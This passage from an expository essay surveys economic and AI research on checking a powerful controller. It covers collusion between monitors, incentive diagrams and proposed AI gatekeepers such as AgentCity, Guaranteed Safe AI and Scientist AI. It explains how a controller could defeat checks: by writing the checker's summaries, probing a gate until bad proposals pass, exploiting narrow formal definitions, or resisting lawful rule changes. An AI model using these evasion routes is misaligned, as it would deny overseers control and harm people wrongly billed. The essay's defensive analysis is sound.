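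Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle, each watching the next. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, replied that guards in a circle have indirect power over their own watchers, which invites collusion, and therefore studied a chain in which a new monitor checks each accusation the previous monitor makes. Nobody in this model has ethical motives, and a monitor who catches someone can take a bribe from that person to stay silent. Investigations cost money and sometimes miss real wrongdoing.

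Honest monitoring then requires rewards or punishments with no upper limit. To stop a monitor from inventing accusations, the fine for a false accusation must be larger than the reward for a true one. To stop the next monitor from taking a bribe to stay silent about a false accusation, the next reward must be at least as large as that fine. So the rewards must keep growing along the chain. If an investigation costs 1 and catches half of all wrongdoing, and the reward can never exceed 10, then under Strulovici's formula each reward must be at least 5% larger than the one before, and would have to pass 10 within 45 rounds. A monitor whom nobody will honestly check can make false accusations without risk, so every earlier monitor also loses the reason to be honest.

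The theorem depends on every pair of neighbours being able to strike a deal, and Strulovici notes that several monitors at each level might make this harder. Hurwicz thought that self-interest could sometimes end the regress without intervenors. But the theorem shows that it can't in a long chain where everyone can bargain with the person they caught, which suggests that intervenors are more important than he thought.

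### The price of an honest verdict

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analyses the smallest group in which such a deal can happen: a principal who wants work done but can't observe it, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on it. In the benefits case, these are the public, the agency and the checker.

In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. If the owner can see every payment between the two, a fixed salary is enough to make the engineer report honestly, because no report pays better than another. The owner would like to pay less when the engineer finds more faults, but if the worker and engineer can secretly pay each other, they do best by reporting few faults and sharing the money. The reports are then not worth paying for, and the owner may as well not hire an engineer.

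Tirole calls this example extreme. If the owner later sees something that depends on the true quality, such as customers' complaints, the engineer's pay can be tied to that instead. For the benefits agency, a similar measure could be the share of debts overturned on appeal, provided that people appeal.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, hiding a violation is worth 10 million to the agency. The agency has to bribe the checker with jobs, contracts and favours, which are worth only half as much to the checker as they cost the agency, so the checker can gain up to 5 million by staying silent. The chance that someone exposes the deal is 0.1, and exposure would cost the checker 20 million, so the expected loss is 2 million. Silence can therefore be worth 3 million on balance, and the reward for reporting the violation must be at least that much to make reporting worth as much as silence.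 Without a reward, the probability of exposure would have to rise to 0.25, because 0.25 × 20 million is 5 million.

Write S for what the agency gains by hiding the violation, k for the share that reaches the checker, p for the probability of exposure, F for its cost to the checker and R for the reward. Honesty then requires

R ≥ kS − pF.

The reward has to grow with the amount at stake. Policy C saves 70 million more than policy A, so up to 35 million could go to the checker. The reward would then have to be 33 million. Without a reward, even certain exposure that cost the checker 20 million would not be enough to deter it. Few public bodies could pay such a reward, and few checkers own enough to lose 20 million.

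Large rewards also tempt a checker to report violations that never happened. How much this matters depends on the evidence. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows, in a stylised model with the same three parties, that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning that others can verify it. A tribunal's ruling that a particular debt was wrong is much easier to verify than a reviewer's impression that a policy is unfair.

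Tirole points out that most hidden transfers are not money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a public accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their employees. Supervisors who spend every day with the people they supervise, and depend on their cooperation, can side with them without being bribed. Tirole thought this could explain why organisations use outside consultants, move civil servants around and rely on impersonal rules, even though a supervisor with long experience and discretion might know better. In Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully after a trial stopped the audited firms from choosing and paying them.

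Like Tirole's impersonal rules, a fixed limit of 100 wrongful debts leaves a checker with less to sell, because the checker has no power to grant exceptions. It could still sell a false count, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else can verify the count.

### Two checkers, or one with a secret test

Two checkers may be harder to buy than one. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied regulators who serve their own interests and found that dividing the tasks and means of monitoring among several of them can limit capture. Boyer and Ponce (2012), in *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform*, reached the same conclusion for bank supervisors. Fraccaroli (2020) notes that in Germany and China the central bank and another agency both supervise banks, and that in theory this helps because banks would need to double their effort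 to control two supervisors.

Another, less obvious advantage comes from what each checker does not know. Suppose, in the example above, that hiding the violation is worth either 4 million or 10 million to the agency, depending on a fact that only a second checker can see. If the first checker demands 10 million for its silence, an agency with only 4 million at stake would refuse and might report the demand. The agency would accept a price of 4 million in either case, but only 2 million of that would reach the checker. That only just covers the checker's expected cost of exposure, so the deal is no longer worth making, and the public has not had to pay any reward.

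Laffont and Martimort derive their result for safe offers of this kind. A checker willing to risk a refusal can still demand 10 million and gain 3 million whenever the larger figure is the true one. The advantage also disappears if the two checkers share what they know, or if a single deal can cover both. The law must also require both approvals. If either checker can approve a policy alone, the agency needs only the one who is easier to win over, so adding a second checker makes capture cheaper.

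A different remedy addresses lazy checkers as well as corrupt ones. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. Bob would report a mismatch every night if he got a bonus for finding one, and would skip the counting if he got a fixed wage. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to know which report will get him paid.

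Suppose that reading a file takes a benefits checker 1 unit of effort and that an outside body plants a violation in 10% of the files. The body pays the checker 10 for reporting a planted violation and 1.11 for clearing a file without one. A checker who clears everything or rejects everything earns about 1 per file on average. A checker who reads the files earns about 2, which leaves 1 after subtracting the effort, so slightly higher payments make reading the better choice. If the body plants violations in only 1% of files, it has to pay 100 for each one reported. Rahman shows that tests can be made arbitrarily rare, but only if the payments can be made arbitrarily large.

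This arrangement is common in practice. Rahman mentions airport screeners who see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens and police officers who find wallets that internal investigators have dropped. A program that checks files doesn't have to be paid to read them, but planted files still measure how often it misses a violation.

Under the literal terms of Ann's deal, Bob loses his wage if he reports a waiter who robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing. In Rahman's model this doesn't matter, because workers who expect an honest report have no reason to break the rules. A real agency might break them anyway, so its checker would need separate protection for reporting violations that nobody planted.

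The remedy also depends on secrecy. Rahman concedes that the contracts do not prevent collusion, since the worker can tell the monitor which nights are tests. He suggests that adding a second worker, whom the monitor would also have to pay off, makes a collusion-proof version possible. For the benefits check, someone other than the agency must plant the files. The planted files must also look like real ones, or the checker can examine the odd ones carefully and approve the rest without scrutiny.

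Keeping the checker's reward secret from the agency can help against bribes. Ortner and Chassang (2016) analysed a principal who randomises the checker's incentives, so that the agency doesn't know how large a bribe would be enough. In the example with 10 million at stake, a known reward of 1.5 million doesn't prevent bribery, because the agency can outbid it by giving up about 7 million. Suppose the reward is instead either zero or slightly over 3 million, with equal probability, and only the checker is told which. The average reward is about the same, but the agency's best offer is now 4 million, which fails whenever the reward is the higher one. Ortner and Chassang warn that whether random incentives are best depends on what the parties already know privately.

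### When the controller gains by influencing its check

A controller can undermine its check without bribing anyone, because the check's verdict affects its score and a search for whatever raises that score gives it an incentive to influence the verdict. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for finding such incentives in a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the system's decision, one for its utility (what it tries to maximise) and one for each relevant quantity in between. An arrow means that one node directly affects another.

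The system has an instrumental control incentive over a quantity X if it could gain by choosing how its decision affects X separately from the decision's other effects. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. If there is such a path, the numbers determine whether the incentive exists and how strong it is.

For the benefits controller, one path is

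choice of policy → wrongful debts → record → verdict → savings.

A gate works partly by giving the controller a possible reason to influence everything along this path. Because savings depend on the verdict, a controller that wants savings has a reason to cause few wrongful debts. Additional arrows are a problem because they let the controller obtain the same verdict while wrongful debts stay high. If the controller classifies the debts, an arrow runs directly from its decision to the record. If it writes the summaries that the checker reads, another arrow runs through the checker's opinion. Either shortcut is worth 70 million to the controller.

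The simplest repair is to remove the controller's influence over the record by having the tax office and the tribunal keep it. The public then loses any information that only the controller has, such as a pattern of errors that no official has noticed.

Another repair leaves the controller able to influence the checker but removes the benefit of doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring a system only for effects that travel along approved causal paths. The designers would estimate what the checker would have thought without the controller's influence, and score the controller as if the checker held that opinion. The controller then gains nothing by persuading the checker, but it also gains nothing by protecting the checker's judgement. It may still confuse the checker by accident, and if the checker rejects a good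 policy because of a misunderstanding, the controller has no reason to clear it up. The designers also need a good enough causal model to estimate the checker's hypothetical opinion.

The rule itself can also be a node. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) considers systems that evaluate every plan by their present objective. A controller that judges the future by today's limit of 100 gains nothing from raising the limit to 10,000, since the extra debts would still be violations under today's rule. But it may have a reason to resist every change to the limit, including a lawful reduction to 50, because its later decisions would follow a different rule from today's.

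Making the controller plan as though its rule will never change removes that reason too. The controller then neither promotes nor resists amendments, but its plans get worse. For example, it may start a two-year recovery programme that next year's rule will forbid. A controller that optimises only today's decision is safer still, because it gains nothing from winning over next year's checker, but it is useless for long-term decisions such as how many caseworkers to train.

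This method assumes that the diagram contains every relevant arrow, just as a shield's guarantee assumes that its model contains everything the environment might do. It also assumes that the system maximises the stated utility, but a neural network trained on past verdicts may pick up phrases that used to win approval without planning anything. The diagrams offer little help against the operator, because engineers can change what a controller gains from a favourable verdict but not what the agency's director gains.

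### Many attempts against an imperfect gate

A checker can be honest and hard to influence and still lose, because the controller can keep trying. Suppose that a gate wrongly passes 1% of bad proposals. If the controller submits 100 bad proposals and the gate's errors are independent of each other, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

At 500 proposals the probability is above 99%. To keep it at 1% over 100 proposals, the gate could miss only about one bad proposal in 10,000.

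A second gate can achieve this if its errors are independent of the first gate's. The table assumes that each gate misses 1% of bad proposals and that a proposal needs approval from both.

| Arrangement | Share of bad proposals that pass | Chance that at least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 1% | 63% |
| Two gates with independent errors | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two gates, the second missing half of what the first misses | 0.5% | 39% |
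| Two gates with identical errors | 1% | 63% |

So an overlap of one half removes most of the benefit. This matters in practice when both gates are language models, because different models often make the same mistakes.

The calculation may overstate how well the gate works, since a capable controller doesn't submit proposals at random. It can learn from each refusal, and if the 1% of bad proposals that pass have something in common, it may work out what. After that, nearly every bad proposal can pass. Limiting submissions slows this down, as does counting refused proposals against the agency. Giving fewer reasons for refusals can also help, though an honest agency then learns less about what the rule requires.

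### Checks that fail together

A controller that is far more capable than its overseers might defeat several different checks at once. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. Rost calls this cognitive comparability and asks what happens to the usual safeguards without it.

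Central banks are his example of a gap that institutions can handle. Their economists know more about monetary policy than most legislators do, but three separate checks still work. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians choose its next leader. A weakness in one check doesn't spread to the others. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are poor, they can look at inflation and choose someone else.

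The legislators can do this because they have staff economists and can see for themselves whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. Rost calls a gap bounded while overseers can still evaluate performance independently, and radical once they can't. Three seemingly separate checks (published reasoning, testimony and sanctions) all depend on this ability. Without it, legislators can't assess the reasoning or testimony, so neither is useful to them. They could still impose sanctions, but they wouldn't know when to do so, and the system might be able to evade them.

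Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate and sorts the failures by what would repair them. Some failures depend on current technology. Better tools for interpreting AI systems could restore much of their accountability, and researchers may yet find a way to keep a very capable system open to correction and shutdown, though nobody has demonstrated one.

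Other failures are hard but familiar problems that call for better institutional design. An authority that performs well tends to acquire new tasks. Legislatures may hand them over, the authority may take them on in a crisis and get approval afterwards, or the limits of its mandate may have been vague from the start. Independent review of those limits could help. Relying on a single system also creates a single point of failure, which using several systems that check one another might avoid.

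Finally, Rost thinks that two failures need new political theory and can't be fixed by redesigning an oversight board. One tradition holds that power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for its use, but it is unclear what this could mean if no human can follow those reasons. Another holds that people are free only if they can effectively contest the power over them, but it is unclear what contesting would mean against a system that outperforms them at everything.

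The joint failure follows almost directly from Rost's definition, because the tests he uses assume mutual understanding and "radical" already means that overseers can't judge for themselves. He replies to this objection that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability and emergency powers under strain on correction. This shows that the tests can tell human institutions apart, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Whether a particular system has passed that point in a particular field is an open empirical question. Overseers might be unable to judge a benefits controller's predictions of who will repay, while any clerk could still use a payslip to check the debts it produces.

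Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, is an example of the first kind. Its calculations were simple, but its developer withheld them, claiming they were a trade secret. Rost accepts that if the reasoning of advanced AI turns out to be hidden only in this way, the problem of legitimacy becomes a technical one.

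### When checking is easier than producing

Overseers may not need to follow the reasoning if they can check the result. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone who has them can multiply them to see whether the answer is right. This check works regardless of how clever or honest the person who found them was.

The same holds for mathematical proofs. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs in Lean, the language the Tether team used for its policy, and a program called a proof checker verified them. Checking a proof one step at a time doesn't require the insight that went into finding it.

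Computer scientists study the gap between finding and checking with problems such as 3-SAT, which asks for values of many yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition in a long list of short ones. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the conditions. Whether finding a solution can be about as easy as checking one is an open question, known as P versus NP, but for oversight it matters only that checking takes little computation.

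A proof checker also solves the problem of repeated attempts. A gate that misses 1% of bad proposals will eventually pass one if the controller keeps submitting them. A correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so submitting more of them doesn't help. The controller would have to find an error in the checker's code, which engineers can keep small, as Anderson wanted for the reference monitor.

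In the benefits agency, the controller could attach a certificate to each debt notice with the income record, the payments and the calculation that the law prescribes. A short program would repeat the calculation and confirm the tax office's signature. Even if the controller used methods that no official understands to decide which cases to examine, it could not send a notice with the wrong sum. This is a counterexample to the idea that a weaker checker must always fail to constrain a stronger controller. Rost himself suggests restricting such systems to fields where people can assess the outcomes.

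The check works only if somebody has first written the rule correctly in a formal language. Mathematicians can usually do this because the statement of a theorem is often short, even when its proof is very long, and many experts can read the statement.

The limit of 100 wrongful debts is harder to formalise. Whether a person owes the money may depend on whether two people live as a couple or whether an official gave misleading advice. To give the computer a definition it can apply, a programmer might define a wrongful debt as "a debt that a tribunal has struck down". The controller can then send wrongful demands to people too ill or too frightened to appeal, and still produce a valid proof that it kept to the limit. A policy's future effects are harder still, because no certificate can prove how claimants will behave next year.

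A proof checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from a definition, so it cannot detect that the definition is too narrow. People have to compare the definition with the law's purpose. An agency that wants policy C can therefore offer to help draft the definition instead of trying to defeat the checker.

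## Proposed designs that put the check outside the controller

An agency that helps define what counts as a wrongful debt may decide the outcome in its own favor before the checker starts work. Several recent designs try to prevent this by settling in advance who writes the rule, who may change it and who supplies the facts. Most have not been implemented, and each depends on a person or component that its designers assume is reliable.

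### Agents that write some of their own rules

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) addresses a harder case than the benefits agency. Hundreds of AI agents with different owners work together online, and no single organisation can set rules for all of them. Ruan and Zhang divide the powers so that the agents legislate, software executes and humans adjudicate.

The agents' laws are smart contracts, programs that are stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) and run as written. If the agents have to split a large job into tasks, for example, five agents sponsor a plan, the group debates it for up to three rounds, and each agent ranks all the competing plans. At least 60% of the agents must take part. A program then checks the winning plan against the constitution, including whether it stays within budget, and another agent turns it into a contract. Anyone can read the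 contract, even if they can't follow an agent's reasoning.

Agents choose the budgets, deadlines and quality standards for their work, but only a human panel can change the constitutional parameters, which include the minimum deposit, the voting quorum and the threshold for freezing a task. The panel can also freeze agents and impose penalties. Every agent has a registered human owner, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. A benefits controller under this system could decide which files to examine first, but it couldn't vote to raise the limit of 100 wrongful debts.

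Even if the panel does nothing, the check's monitoring program compares each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the task if the two differ too much. But tasks that look normal go ahead without human approval, so a well-disguised violation passes if the panel isn't paying attention.

The panel has at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Each member pays a deposit, and the deposits add up to the value of the mission, so seven members would deposit 1 million each for a mission worth 7 million. By Ruan and Zhang's formula, a briber would have to cover five deposits, or 5 million, and they call bribery irrational at that price. But an attacker who stood to gain the full 7 million would still make a profit. Taking a member's deposit also requires a two-thirds vote of the panel itself, so three corrupt members out of seven could block it. This makes the proposal's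 separate watchdog important.

A larger gap is that Ruan and Zhang assume four "clerk" agents are trustworthy and leave attacks on them to later work. These agents register participants, run the debates, brief the voters and translate the winning plan into code. They can't vote, and contracts limit their powers, but a corrupt clerk could still slant the evidence or influence which options reach the ballot. Ruan and Zhang also state that no defence remains if someone compromises the human panel while most of the agents are hostile.

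A planned experiment with 200 agents will compare no rules, rules in the agents' instructions, enforced contracts and the full system. As of April 2026, only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts had been run. In the full experiment, a program with fixed decision rules will stand in for the human panel, so the results can't show whether real adjudicators would stay honest and attentive.

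The NetX Foundation, where Ruan and Zhang work, has a broader plan along the same lines, described in Ruan (2026), *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. Agents work inside protected hardware that produces signed evidence of what ran there. An independent branch verifies each result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs on blockchain rules. Ruan argues that placing overseers and the agents they oversee in separate institutions prevents regulatory capture. It should make capture harder, but Tirole's engineer and worker also had separate jobs and could still share the gains from a false report. The plan's case study, on settling cross-border payments, describes how the system would work and reports no trial.

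### Some rules harder to change than others

AgentCity divides rules into two groups: those that agents may change and those they may not. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, asks how difficult each rule should be to change.

Ghoroghi considers an office building where separate AI agents act for the electricity grid, the building's operator and the tenants. An independent verifier sits between the agents and the equipment. It uses a simplified model of the building to predict what each command would do, and blocks any that would break a rule. Control engineers already have filters like this, and the verified fallback comes from the Simplex architecture. Ghoroghi adds the institutions around the filter.

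In his example, the operator and the tenants have agreed on a summer temperature of 21 to 26 degrees. The tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment. A separate limit of 28 degrees protects occupants who have no part in the bargain, including those most vulnerable to heat. Changing that limit requires notice, consent from every class of party, and human approval.

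One afternoon, the grid's agent offers to pay for a power cut of 120 kilowatts. The operator's agent proposes a cut of 150, because the payment rises with the reduction. The model predicts a peak temperature of 27.5 degrees, give or take 1.2. The pessimistic figure of 28.7 exceeds the 28-degree limit, so the verifier rejects the plan. Four seconds after receiving the proposal, it returns the rules that the plan would break, the margin it applied and the hours in question. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building beforehand and cut 120 kilowatts. The pessimistic peak is now 27.9 degrees, so the plan passes.

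The verifier applies the safety margin only to the protected limit. It uses the central forecast for the agreed comfort range, because the parties to that agreement can put a price on the risk. If a benefits check worked the same way, a policy forecast to cause 80 wrongful debts, give or take 40, would fail a protected limit of 100.

An agent that disagrees with a refusal can appeal to an independent audit body, where people decide the case. The building's sensors can show that the verifier wrongly allowed a command, but nobody can observe what would have happened if it had allowed a command it refused, so the auditors have to replay refusals on a more detailed model. Ghoroghi wants compensation for both kinds of error but leaves open who should pay. He also notes that compensation comes too late for someone who has to sit in an overheated room.

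To stop agents from finding weak spots in the model through repeated attempts, Ghoroghi would limit resubmissions and penalise agents whose results keep turning out worse than forecast.

To decide which rules need protection, he adapts a test by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. It compares the worst harm that could result if the parties present can easily change a rule, often harm to people who are absent, with the worst harm from the delay and rigidity that protection brings. If the first is greater, the rule should be hard to change. The limit of 100 wrongful debts would probably qualify, since the people who would receive the letters have no say in setting it, but the layout of the letters would not. The test partly fills a gap in Staunæs's proposal, which didn't settle whose agreement a new floor should require.

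The verifier works only if its sensor readings are accurate and commands have no other route to the equipment. Ghoroghi points out that a faked reading or an outside override would defeat it even if the rules stayed the same, so he calls for authenticated sensors and a gateway that accepts commands only from the verifier. His paper is a research agenda, and the figures in the example are illustrative. One of its open questions is what to do when a heatwave and a broken chiller leave no command that satisfies every protected rule.

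Making a rule hard to amend also doesn't help if the people who can amend it are captured. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) gives the example of an employee who discovers that an institution is defrauding the public and whose superiors forbid disclosure. Their order is formally authorised, but Chang denies that it is legitimate.

Chang proposes a layer that examines an objective before an AI system pursues it. One part adjusts the objective to account for long-term effects, everyone affected and irreversible losses. Another, the admissibility interface, checks for actions that deceive people, exclude those affected, concentrate power without accountability or prevent later challenges. If it flags an action, the layer can suspend that action, choose a reversible holding measure or refer the case for further review.

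A separate revision channel lets people change the layer's rules but protects some of them against changes a captured institution might later demand. Chang compares this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. To count as legitimate, an authority must follow the right procedure, be accountable in practice and show no signs of capture. If the benefits agency's director raises the limit through the proper procedure, the director meets the first condition, and legitimacy then depends on who judges the other two. Chang concedes that judging them is hard in a captured institution. The proposal is conceptual and includes no formulas or tests.

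### Permission that expires

In AgentCity, an agent can carry on unless someone stops it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes the opposite default. An AI agent can run only under a signed licence that gives it a limited amount of computing power for a limited time. When either runs out, the chip stops. The agent needs a new licence for each period, and each licence requires support from the people the agent affects.

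Those people pay into one fund to let the agent run or into another to halt it. If the contributions to a fund are c₁ to cₘ, its effective support is

S = (√c₁ + … + √cₘ)².

Suppose five supporters pay 4 each and one opponent pays 36. The opponent pays more than all the supporters together, but the supporters score 100 and the opponent scores 36. The formula favors broad support over wealth. It also makes fake identities very valuable, because an opponent who splits the same 36 among nine accounts scores 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system ensures that each account belongs to a different person.

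The agent may run if it passes an outside safety test, its support S⁺ reaches a minimum, and S⁺ exceeds the opposition S⁻ by a set margin. The margin may be larger for starting than for continuing. The agent then receives computing power

β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻)),

where ρ converts net support into computing power and Γ is a safety ceiling. No contribution from anyone can raise Γ. A popular agent gets more computing power than an unpopular one, but only up to a limit that its popularity doesn't affect.

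The model assumes this limit and does not specify how to keep the certifier independent. It also lets the deployer, the organisation running the agent, choose the minimum support and the margins, subject to some conditions. An agency could therefore require very little support unless the law set these numbers. Whoever holds the key that signs licences has the final say, so Chandra and colleagues suggest giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent, or dividing it among representatives.

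Hardware can attest which model ran and how much computing power it used, but it can't detect whether anyone came to harm, so a trusted body has to decide that, and its decisions must be open to appeal. Chandra and colleagues think the main unsolved problem is that the agent may influence the people who vote on it, by persuading them, faking public support or behaving well until they trust it.

They rate public services such as benefits as only a medium fit, partly because computing power is an imperfect means of control there, since an agency needs very little of it to send ten thousand letters. For catastrophic or irreversible harm, they consider a market inappropriate and rely on the safety ceiling. They report no trial, but they prove several theorems about when the gate opens, some of which assume everyone knows how much the agent matters to everyone else.

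### Gatekeepers for advanced AI

Two other designs are meant for AI systems that may be more capable than the people checking them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

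The specification for the benefits agency could be that the probability of more than 100 wrongful debts stays below 1 in 1,000. The world model would have to cover tax records, caseworkers and how claimants respond to letters. The verifier would approve a policy only if it came with a certificate showing that the limit holds in every situation the model allows.

As with a shield, the weak point is the world model, which might wrongly assume, for example, that everyone with a wrongful debt will appeal. AI systems could help write the model, but then the AI being checked may again be supplying the evidence used to check it, unless people or independent programs can test what it wrote.

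Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop gatekeepers of this kind for particular fields. Of the three parts, the verifier has probably benefited most from progress since 2024, because AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs. That progress doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate model of how a population will react to a policy.

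*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checker that estimates an action's risk instead of proving the action safe. This checker, called Scientist AI, would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate were low enough.

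The guardrail's decision can depend on how it combines the theories. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%, while another has a probability of 10% and puts it at 20%. The average risk is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would allow the action. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible, in this case 20%, and block the action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues derived bounds for cautious guardrails of this type and tested them in a small simulated problem.

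A checker without goals would not want a job at the agency or a share of the savings, so it would lack the motives in Tirole's and Strulovici's models. It can still be wrong, and the controller may find actions whose danger the checker underestimates. Its training must also avoid rewarding predictions that come true only because someone acted on them, or the checker could gain by influencing events, which the design is supposed to rule out. The operator may still choose the threshold and the definition of harm, and an honest checker would apply even a narrow definition.

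The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not report a working Scientist AI. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

### Who controls what

The table compares the six main designs by who controls each part of the check.

| | AgentCity | Resourced Authority | Architectural Wisdom | Building verifier | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI as guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
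| Who writes the rule? | Humans write the constitution, agents the working rules | A certifier sets the ceiling, the deployer the margins | A human authority that counts as legitimate | The parties agree ordinary rules; protected rules stand above them | People write the specification | People define harm and set the threshold |
| Who generates the options? | The agents | The deployer and its agent | The AI system | The building's agents | The AI system | The AI system |
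| Who can veto? | A compliance program, a monitor and the human panel | The safety test and the affected people | The layer, which can also refer cases upwards | The verifier | The verifier | The guardrail |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Clerk agents and activity logs | Hardware records and a trusted judge of harm | The software on which the system runs | Sensors and a model of the building | The world model | Training data and inferred theories |
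| Who can amend the check? | The human panel | The certifier and the deployer | People, through the revision channel | Every class of party, with human approval, for protected rules | Not settled | Not settled |
| What if the checker is silent? | Only tasks that the monitor flags stop | The licence expires and the agent stops | The layer can hold the action | The building keeps its standing schedule | Nothing gets a certificate | Depends on how the operator installs it |
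| Which route stays open by assumption? | Evidence and options, through the clerks | Influenced checker, through the certifier or the voters | Influenced checker, if the authority is captured | Evidence and bypass, through sensors and overrides | Evidence, through the world model | Edited rule, through the threshold or definition |
| How far has it got? | Five-agent pilots | Theorems | Concept | Worked example | Framework and research programme | Research plan and a small simulation of a related guardrail |

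The designs differ most in what happens when the checker doesn't respond. A benefits agency has a reason to keep its checker staffed if its debt software stops by default, but it can gain from leaving posts vacant if the software continues. If the same software also pays benefits, though, stopping it when a licence expires could leave people without money for food. The building's standing schedule is a better model for such payments, provided that somebody has tested the schedule and keeps it ready.

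### Whose computers the check runs on

An operator could run several of these checks on its own computers. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that such an arrangement isn't governance at all. A football match officiated by one of the teams has no referee, and Sawaf thinks a company likewise can't govern an AI system through a check that runs on the same infrastructure and under the same management as the system.

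The argument for an outside check is partly technical and partly institutional. If an AI model judges its own compliance, whatever corrupts its behaviour can corrupt its judgement too. If a company installs the filters on its own product, it can weaken or remove them. Sawaf grants that an internal check may be extremely capable, but outsiders would still have only the company's word for what it found.

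The technical argument for putting the check outside the controller is strong when a model grades itself and much weaker for a proof checker. If the agency publishes a certificate, anyone can check it on another computer, so where the agency first ran the checker matters little. Physical distance doesn't guarantee independence. A checker in another company's data centre still depends on the agency if the agency pays for it and can replace it at will. Conversely, the licensed chip in Chandra and colleagues' design sits in the operator's building, but someone else can hold the key that controls it.

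Who controls the keys and the routes to action therefore seems to matter more than where the check is located. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, states these conditions for company software in which AI components propose actions and a separate layer authorises them. The layer's guarantee holds only if every path to action passes through a correct enforcement point, the keys are intact, and the action carried out is the one the layer approved. A company that runs the whole system can break any of these conditions itself. Goujon's model is conceptual and has no test results.

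Sawaf proposes a judgement layer between the AI system and its users. Requests would pass through it before reaching the system, and responses before taking effect. The layer would apply rules from public authorities, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. Sawaf describes the architecture but leaves testing to later research. The company would still have to connect its system to the layer, and might bypass it when using the system internally, so the design needs a law that requires the connection and covers internal use. When the state is the operator, the ministry that wants the savings might also write the layer's rules. The check would then be outside the agency's computers but still under the same political control.

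### The right to see what was left out

In all six designs, the system under review or its operator supplies the options. Someone then has to put those options and the evidence for them into a file that a checker can read. Whoever does this can gain the kind of power that document handlers had at the Chinese court, a danger Niu calls the Chancellor Trap.

Under the Ming dynasty this happened through drafting. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 to keep power in his own hands, but no emperor could answer all the reports from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. An emperor who rejected a draft had to study the case and write the reply himself, so the draft usually became the decision. AgentCity's clerks are in a similar position because they brief the voters and write the final contract.

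A list of sources shows only what the system used, so Niu argues for a right to audit omissions as well. Each important decision would come with a record of the material the system showed the official, the material it found but excluded, and the passages it cut for length. Every exclusion would carry a standard reason, such as "duplicate" or "too old". The record could describe excluded documents without revealing their full contents.

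For the benefits agency, the record would show which data the controller consulted about a claimant and which it ignored or gave little weight. One missing payslip might be an accident, but if the controller leaves out payslips in thousands of cases, nearly always when they would reduce the claimant's debt, an auditor can see the pattern without access to the model's inner workings.

Niu would also make approval slower in high-stakes cases. Officials would have to open the evidence or write down their reasons before signing, and each draft would come with a counterargument. Private companies have little reason to accept such delays, so Niu expects the delays to come mainly from regulation and public procurement rules. Niu describes these measures as proposals and doesn't test them.

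The audit is incomplete because a system can list only the material it found and then excluded. If it never searched the payslip archive, no payslips appear among the exclusions. Someone outside the agency therefore has to keep the log of searches and know which archives exist. Likewise, if the controller never drafts policy A, even a complete record of rejected drafts will not contain it, so claimants' groups or a tribunal would need the right to submit policy A to the checker themselves.

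## Experiments on human and AI checkers

Even if claimants' groups win the right to submit policy A to the checker, the checker still has to count the policy's wrongful debts honestly. Experiments can show whether checkers count honestly and what makes them do so more often. The most informative experiment concerned factory pollution.

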